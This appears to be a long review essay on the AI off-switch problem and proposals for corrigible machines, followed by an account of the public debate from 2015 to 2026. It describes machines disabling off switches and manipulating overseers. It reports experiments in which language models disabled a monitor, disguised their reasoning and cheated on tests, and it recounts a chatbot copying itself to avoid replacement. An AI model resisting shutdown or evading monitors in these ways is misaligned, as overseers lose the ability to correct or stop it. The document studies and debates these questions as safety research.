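This works only if the machine counts the catastrophe as a loss. A machine that cares only about paperclips might learn from the same request that people are in danger and carry on anyway. Thorstad accepts this, but argues that anyone who uses the theorem to predict disaster has to defend the assumption that machines will care so little about people. He compares a machine with his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but "will not eat me". The comparison shows that imperfect obedience needn't be catastrophic, but not that training will give machines even a dog's regard for people.

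Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that regard for people isn't enough if a machine is sure of its goal and its competence. Suppose it wants to maximize the welfare of eight billion people, and a thousand of them have the power to stop it. The machine has no reason to kill anybody, but it may have a reason to manipulate those thousand. Even if this destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in eight million. Clark makes an explicit exception for machines that are uncertain of their objectives, if the conditions of the off-switch theorem hold. The exception would no longer cover a machine that has learned all it can from people, as in Yudkowsky's objection about fully updated deference.

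### Machines that don't compare long and short lives

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed training machines to have **incomplete preferences**. The machine can prefer one outcome to another if it runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between outcomes with different running times. Unlike ordinary indifference, this lack of preference remains however much either outcome improves. The research machine might have no preference between finding three facts in a short run and five in a long one, and still have none if the long run would yield five hundred.

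Suppose Robbie will make 10 good bookings if Harriet switches him off at noon and 20 if she leaves him on until evening, and each is equally likely. Blocking the switch would take as long as one booking but give him a 99 percent chance of running until evening. A robot that maximizes expected bookings blocks the switch, because doing so raises the expected number from 15 to about 18.9. A robot of Thornley's kind compares blocking with not blocking separately for each running time. Blocking gives 9 bookings instead of 10 if he stops at noon, and 19 instead of 20 if he stops in the evening. He leaves the switch alone because blocking is worse in both cases.

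The robot would leave the switch alone for the same reason even if the bookings were bad for Harriet, or if it were making paperclips nobody wanted. It doesn't need to learn anything from her decision to press the switch. Designers could therefore switch it off safely without first teaching it human values.

Developers would still have to produce this unusual pattern of preferences. Thornley's training method gives the machine less reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so it learns to vary them at random. Thorstad describes tests by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths, and how many coins it collected relative to the most possible for each length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

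A machine can score well on the second measure and collect far fewer coins than it could. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers two, an ordinary agent delays shutdown and gets two. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad objects that staying on longer is often the right thing to do. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

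A machine with incomplete preferences might make a series of choices that leaves it worse off than necessary. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which such a machine can avoid this and remain willing to shut down.

Another way to do without uncertainty is to make shutdown the machine's main goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses this approach, in which a machine capable of escaping its restraints would use that ability to turn itself off. However, it might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

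### Accepting correction whatever the goal is

Rubi Hudson did much of the work on another alternative while visiting Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that the off-switch result "depends on the AI agent already trying to optimize a human's utility function", which nobody yet knows how to ensure. The transformation instead converts almost any goal into a version that accepts correction.

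The proposal begins by letting the machine refuse correction without penalty. For example, a coffee robot may have to pass a spot where it has a 50 percent chance of receiving a shutdown signal. It can take a detour to disable the signal, but this delays the coffee. If the robot can refuse to shut down, it has no reason to take the detour.

The designers then replace the robot's reward. For each action, it receives the value that its original goal would predict if it refused all shutdown signals, whether or not it actually refuses them. It also gets a small bonus for accepting them. If the coffee is worth 10, the detour reduces this by 1 and the bonus is 0.1, its options are as follows:

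| Action | Value under original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable signal, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable signal, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to go directly and shut down if the signal comes. The robot receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, so it gains nothing by staying on to collect more later.

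Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't place a value on its own survival. Until someone requests a change, the machine performs as well as it would have with the original goal, provided the world responds to its actions in the same way. Transforming the goal also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. Carey's faulty cleaning robot would still reach for the bleach, but it would stop when told to.

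The guarantee covers the machine's reasons for interfering, but not every action that has the effect of interfering. If the detour in the coffee example also led to a better café and raised the value of the trip to 11, the robot would take it and disable the signal on the way. Hudson recommends attaching at least a small penalty to any interference with the correction system. The method also requires the machine to predict what would happen if it refused correction, so it must sometimes be able to refuse during training.

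In one of two grid-world experiments, the transformation usually produced the intended behavior and the standard methods almost never did. In the other, a large reward for accepting changes worked about as well as the transformation. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When also told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. When the instructions described the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent.

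The models still tried to cheat 92 percent of the time, so the transformation made them accept being caught without making them more honest about the task. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when the instructions describe it, but not whether training would make them adopt one.

### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, keeps the off-switch game almost intact. It starts from the partially observable version and lets the machine send messages. But instead of sharing one payoff with the human, the machine has five utilities, listed here from most to least important:

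1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing its ordinary task

The machine maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety utilities. Suppose any booking is worth between −60 and 60 to Harriet. If irreversible actions carry the maximum penalty, weights of 243, 123, 122, 121 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. Waiting scores 1 on the first utility and acting without permission scores −1, a weighted difference of 486. Truthfulness, reversibility and the booking can together make a difference of at most 244 + 121 + 120 = 485, so Robbie always waits.

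Robbie waits no matter how sure he is about the hotel or how many mistakes Harriet makes, because his designers reward him for waiting. This removes the cases in which a robot in the original game overrules her. But he also asks about every booking, including ones she would certainly accept. Freedman and Gleave saw the same problem with a household robot that always asks permission. Robbie now carries out Harriet's bad decisions too, and the proof that he benefits her on average assumes that she is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense.

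Nayebi extends the result to machines that learn the five utilities imperfectly. In a single round, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. A further theorem covers many rounds, but only for machines that barely plan ahead. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the five weighted utilities can reach, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make that total more than 4.5α₄. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means a reward one step later counts for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one.

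The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever violate these rules. One could build a machine that misbehaves only if some computer program eventually stops, and no procedure can predict whether every program will stop. It is feasible, however, to check a limited number of steps. Designers would still have to measure truthfulness and the other safety utilities accurately, and Nayebi notes that existing tests for some of them work for short chats but not yet for agents that run for hours.

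### Shutdown as a special assistance game

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon stay closer to Russell. They adopt his three principles and agree that a machine must represent its uncertainty in order to defer to people who make mistakes. They add that some apparent mistakes come from the way researchers collect preferences.

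Suppose Harriet cares about quiet and the view, and can't say whether a quiet room facing a wall is better or worse than a noisy one facing the sea. If she has to choose on a form, she may pick the quiet room on Monday and the noisy one on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she can rank any two rooms will conclude that she chooses unreliably, and if it has no uncertainty about her preferences, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues proved that letting her say she can't compare the rooms removes this problem. They point out that developers who train language models on human preferences usually force people to choose. Thornley's proposal also involves options that can't be ranked, but the gaps are in the machine's preferences rather than the human's.

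One later approach treats shutdown as an assistance game in which each option combines an action on the task with a choice about whether to shut down. The human's command tells the robot whether she wants it to shut down or stay on. If the value of the task and the value of complying are independent, the robot can add them together. But the bonus for complying must exceed anything the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. If a hotel booking is worth between −40 and +60, a bonus of 150 is enough for one booking but not for two, where the robot might gain up to 200 by ignoring a shutdown command. Designers can't fix this by making the bonus infinite, because every option that complies would then have the same infinite value, and the robot couldn't choose between a good hotel and a bad one.

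Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and considers how well they perform the task only to break ties. No number of good bookings can outweigh a shutdown command, but the robot can still tell good hotels from bad ones. They recommend building this ranking in because a robot could easily fail to learn it from examples of people's choices.

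In this design, uncertainty explains why the robot consults Harriet about hotels, but not why it obeys a shutdown command. The authors assume that the command is simple enough for people to get right, so they allow for human error only in judgments about the task. They admit that strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never drive, because every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier to handle as long as something can safely take over, as a pilot does when the autopilot is switched off. But if each check of the off switch made compliance even slightly more likely, a robot that gave absolute priority to obeying shutdown commands could spend all its time checking the switch instead of booking a room.

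### Correcting a robot without switching it off

Other researchers apply the game's idea to corrections in general. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a proposal for long-term AI assistants, cites the game and recommends that an assistant remain uncertain about what its user wants and treat correction as evidence rather than as failure.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac show that being uncertain and open to evidence isn't always enough. In their block-building example, the human wants one of two shapes. For the shape she wants, the next block has to go at the side. For the other, it could go at the side or on top. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning expects to see a block at the side all of the time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. If it begins with probability b that she wants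 the first, seeing her place a block at the side raises this to

2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, the result is only 0.4, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Putting the block on top instead also fits the wrong shape, and the robot completes it. Whenever b is below one third, she has no move that will stop it.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that she chose her move to tell it something. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can take a block at the side as evidence that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac proved that in a certain class of games this lets the human direct the robot to any goal in one step, whatever it believed at the start. Milli and Dragan had warned that robots do worse if they wrongly assume people are teaching them. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even when the assumption is wrong, such a robot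 responds more readily to what people do and is less likely to be overconfident about their goals.

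## Did the argument change the public debate about switching AI off?

The argument probably helped make AI risk a respectable subject for researchers, but it did not win over its best-known critics. Russell was answering the claims, often made together, that people can simply turn off a dangerous machine and that a machine will not resist unless its designers give it an instinct to survive. In 2026, people were still arguing about the second claim and still using the example of fetching coffee.

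### What skeptics were saying in 2015

In their introduction, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite two sources from 2015 for this dispute. One is a public debate that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held that June. Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for early work on the risks, while Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, thought that talk of catastrophe was doing harm.

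The off-switch paper refers to comments about switching machines off, but in the press accounts Russell is the one who raises the subject. According to InsideSources, he suggested that powerful machines could be dangerous, especially if they figured out how to avoid being turned off. The skeptics quoted in these accounts made other arguments. In CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*, the computer scientist Manuela Veloso said that a robot that plays soccer very well in 2050 still won't know how to scramble eggs. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, she also doubted that one system would ever combine abilities such as language and planning, which language models have since done.

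Atkinson told the audience that, for a very long time, they should expect "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality". Even if he was right, that would not refute Russell's argument, because the coffee robot only has to compare plans, which doesn't require self-awareness.

Atkinson was also worried about research funding. He supported safety research, but ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) records his warning that doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds or create a backlash. Hadfield-Menell later guessed that some of the paper's opponents were mainly afraid of funding cuts. Atkinson had raised that concern openly, though he ran a policy institute rather than a laboratory.

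The other source is Tech Insider's September 2015 email interview with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook. The interview also appears on Business Insider as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. LeCun thought AI systems would probably have emotions, but not necessarily human ones. He saw "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." and suggested building in altruism instead.

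Russell quotes this remark in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. He joins it to a later sentence from the interview, in which LeCun says AIs won't have "destructive 'emotions'" unless people build them in. LeCun wrote that sentence about Hollywood robots, which he saw as caricatures of greed, jealousy and the desire to dominate. Russell answers the first remark, the one that matters for the off switch, with the coffee argument.

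### Does anyone have to build in self-preservation?

LeCun and Russell argued about this directly in the autumn of 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. According to its subtitle, AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and Russell joined the discussion in the comments.

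Russell restated the coffee argument as a toy Markov decision process in which a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

In a comment reproduced by the French website Parlons Futur, LeCun accepted the logic but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them terrible objectives with no safeguards. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers could also penalize dangerous behavior, or build a second machine solely to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for a robot because they would fight back.

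A simple inequality covers both positions. Suppose finishing the task is worth V to the robot, somebody will switch it off with probability p, and interfering with the switch costs it c. If it interferes, it gets V − c, and if it doesn't, it expects (1 − p)V. It therefore interferes when

pV > c.

In Russell's example c is zero, so any chance of being switched off gives the robot a reason to interfere. LeCun's safeguards and Zador's angry humans both make c larger. If the coffee is worth 10, p is 2 percent and c is 1, the robot would gain 0.2 by interfering and lose 1, so it leaves the switch alone. But if its task is worth 1,000, it would gain 20 by interfering, and a penalty of 1 is far too small to deter it.

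Russell was right that self-preservation can arise without anyone building it in, but designers can outweigh it, as LeCun said. To do that, they have to make the penalty for interfering larger than anything the machine could gain, and apply it to every way of interfering. Russell doubts that anyone can cover every way, for the same reason that he expects a capable machine to find loopholes in rules.

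LeCun also argued that subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in objectives do. His evidence was that orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social, don't try to dominate others. This example shows that an intelligent creature need not seek power, but it is weaker evidence about subgoals, because an orangutan that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating anyone.

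### Would designers be so careless?

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker made much the same objection as LeCun. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) quotes him as saying that the disaster stories require people who can design an all-powerful AI, yet are "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it.

In the Facebook discussion, Russell offered Facebook, LeCun's employer, as a counterexample. Its software reached billions of people for hours a day, which gave it great power even though it was not especially intelligent, and the company had set it to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had dropped that objective several years earlier and had made other changes as problems appeared. He thought societies had always worked this way, revising laws and contracts when people found loopholes. Russell took the change as proof that competent people had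 put the wrong objective into a powerful system.

LeCun then suggested that the two of them might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective people could not change.

Facebook could change its software's objective because the software had no way of stopping it. LeCun's plan to fix problems as they arise depends on the machine letting people fix them, and Russell was asking whether it would. Soares and colleagues had studied almost exactly this problem in "Corrigibility".

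Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to mediate. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1 percent risk to humanity's survival. Bengio said he liked Russell's use of uncertainty, which would make a machine avoid actions that might hurt people. A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, describes the exchange as historically important but unlikely to have changed anyone's mind significantly.

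### Too far away to matter

In his June 2016 slides, Russell listed nine reasons people had given for not paying attention to the risk. One was "we can just switch it off." Others were that superintelligent AI would never happen, that it was too soon to worry, and that the people who did worry were Luddites. Even a perfect theorem about off switches would not have answered most of the nine.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the world was already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison was a plan to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe. He also argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take, and that nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069.

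Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, used a survey to argue that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, counting anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that he could just as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. In a 2016 Scientific American article, Russell wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan for superintelligence.

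Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's main AI laboratory, developed the skeptical case at greater length. When Filan asked where to find the other side of the argument, Hadfield-Menell recommended a long blog post in which, he said, Brooks had in effect answered the off-switch game, but he didn't give its title. Brooks's best-known essay of the period is *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). MIT Technology Review published an adapted version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), which doesn't mention the game.

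In the magazine version, Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not work out how it functioned, so he would not know its limits and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who describe future superintelligence are in the same position. Nobody can refute a claim about what the machine will do if its limits are unknown.

This is a fair criticism of one of Russell's usual replies, that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect it. A machine could think of a countermeasure and be unable to carry it out. The off-switch game is less open to the criticism because its rules specify exactly what the robot can do, including disabling its switch. Anyone who thinks a real machine couldn't do that can reject the assumption.

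Brooks also wrote that people would have time to adjust, because "really grumpy machines" would appear long before any evil superintelligence, and merely annoying ones before that. This early warning depends on weaker machines showing the same faults as stronger ones, but a machine with a reason to disable its off switch may leave the switch alone for years because it has no way to reach it. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) argued that badly designed objectives had done little serious harm until recently only because AI was not especially smart and mostly stayed in the lab.

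Russell also quotes Brooks's view that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. He replies that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well. If its objective leaves out something people care about, it can know it is damaging that thing and have no reason to stop. Similarly, making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

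Some of the skeptics' evidence is now out of date. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised an earlier essay by Brooks for correcting myths about the AI of its day. In 2017, Brooks pointed out that a program able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but language models now answer such questions easily.

### What a theorem can settle

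The off-switch game settles one point in this debate by showing that a machine maximizing the expected value of a fixed goal can resist being switched off even if its designers did not build in a desire to live.

The theorem does not establish whether companies will build machines of this kind. LeCun raised this in 2019, when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it carried out its task without consulting that objective, so it could not invent a new strategy such as disabling a switch. In a comment quoted in The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), he said "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

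AI agents now carry out long plans on computers, so nobody can dismiss the question as LeCun did. But an agent that makes plans doesn't necessarily pursue the same goal in every situation. The off-switch game starts from a description of the machine's goals and beliefs, so researchers have to test trained systems to find out how they behave.

### *Human Compatible* and the Reith Lectures

*Human Compatible* brought the argument to many more people. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* described the book as more practical and down-to-earth than others on the subject. Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review*, published in January 2020 on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that the book's existence mattered almost as much as its contents because it proved that a leading AI scientist considered the risk worth a book. He could imagine his mother reading it and nodding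 along, whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had seemed deliberately strange.

Alexander thought Russell achieved this partly by starting with familiar worries about deepfakes, biased algorithms and social media, and by presenting the future robot as a sort of household butler. He was less happy with the use of familiar worries, because he considered many of them exaggerated and thought only a careful reader would notice Russell's own qualifications.

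Alexander explained the positive proposal well and identified a problem with the robot's prior beliefs. If someone values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a robot that never considered this possibility can't learn it. But a robot that considers every possible pattern may never be able to generalize.

His summary of why people can't just switch a machine off was less accurate. He wrote that a "truly malicious" AI would hide its malice and prevent people from disabling it. Russell's point was that the machine doesn't have to be malicious. The Next Web's report had a similar problem, since it introduced the exchange with LeCun as a debate about whether AI would "rise up and murder us all".

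In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. Prospect's account of the lectures prints his three principles in full, so the idea of a machine that is uncertain about its objective had clearly reached a general audience. The account compares the principles to Asimov's laws, although Russell had said in the book that they were not laws for machines to obey. It also describes a machine that constantly asks whether it is doing the right thing and whether people want it to stop, whereas in the theory a machine asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

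The lectures also covered autonomous weapons, whose dangers uncertainty about preferences does little to address. A weapon that defers perfectly to its owner does not protect the people its owner wants to kill. Russell had long campaigned against such weapons, so his public work already included calls to limit what people may build, as well as his proposal for how to build AI.

Hadfield-Menell thought the off-switch paper had "not really" persuaded its opponents but had helped make the subject less taboo. The second claim is plausible, but the paper's influence is hard to separate from that of Bostrom's book, the 2015 open letter and rapid progress in AI.

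### The same argument in 2026

The dispute has since moved from imaginary robots to tests of real chatbots. In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and another pioneer of deep learning, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that people planned to replace it. He concluded that it didn't want to be shut down.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that in such tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a safety document from the AI company Anthropic.

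The instruction makes the test poor evidence that chatbots "want to survive like we do", as Hinton put it. But it makes the chatbot's situation quite similar to the coffee robot's, because both have one overriding goal, face shutdown and have a way to avoid it. The result therefore supports Russell's claim about machines with fixed goals. It doesn't show how often a chatbot would do the same thing without being told that only the goal mattered.

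When Quanta questioned Hinton, he gave Omohundro's general argument that survival helps with almost any goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave this way. Someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't first try to acquire the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop her.

Mitchell's example is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always leads to single-minded planning. It is also close to what Russell wants from a machine. A person fetching coffee for a friend cares about more than the coffee, and if the friend calls out to stop, she assumes there is a reason. Russell objects that the standard model produces machines without these other concerns.

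The magazine also interviewed Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who thinks a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body that it must constantly maintain. On this view, survival can't be a mere subgoal. He may be right about caring, but Russell's argument requires only that the machine choose plans in which it stays on, not that it care about survival. Mitchell herself warned that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

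Russell has become more worried. In 2021 he told an interviewer that he did not feel visceral fear of the danger. When the same interviewer asked again for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he said "it feels quite a lot closer". By then he was president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

Journalists still associate Russell with a change in how people design machines. In August 2026, Air Mail credited him with calling since the 1990s for "a relatively straightforward change in approach", which few people took seriously until ChatGPT appeared. In fact, he proposed the change only in the 2010s, and by his own account it would mean rebuilding most of the established methods of AI.
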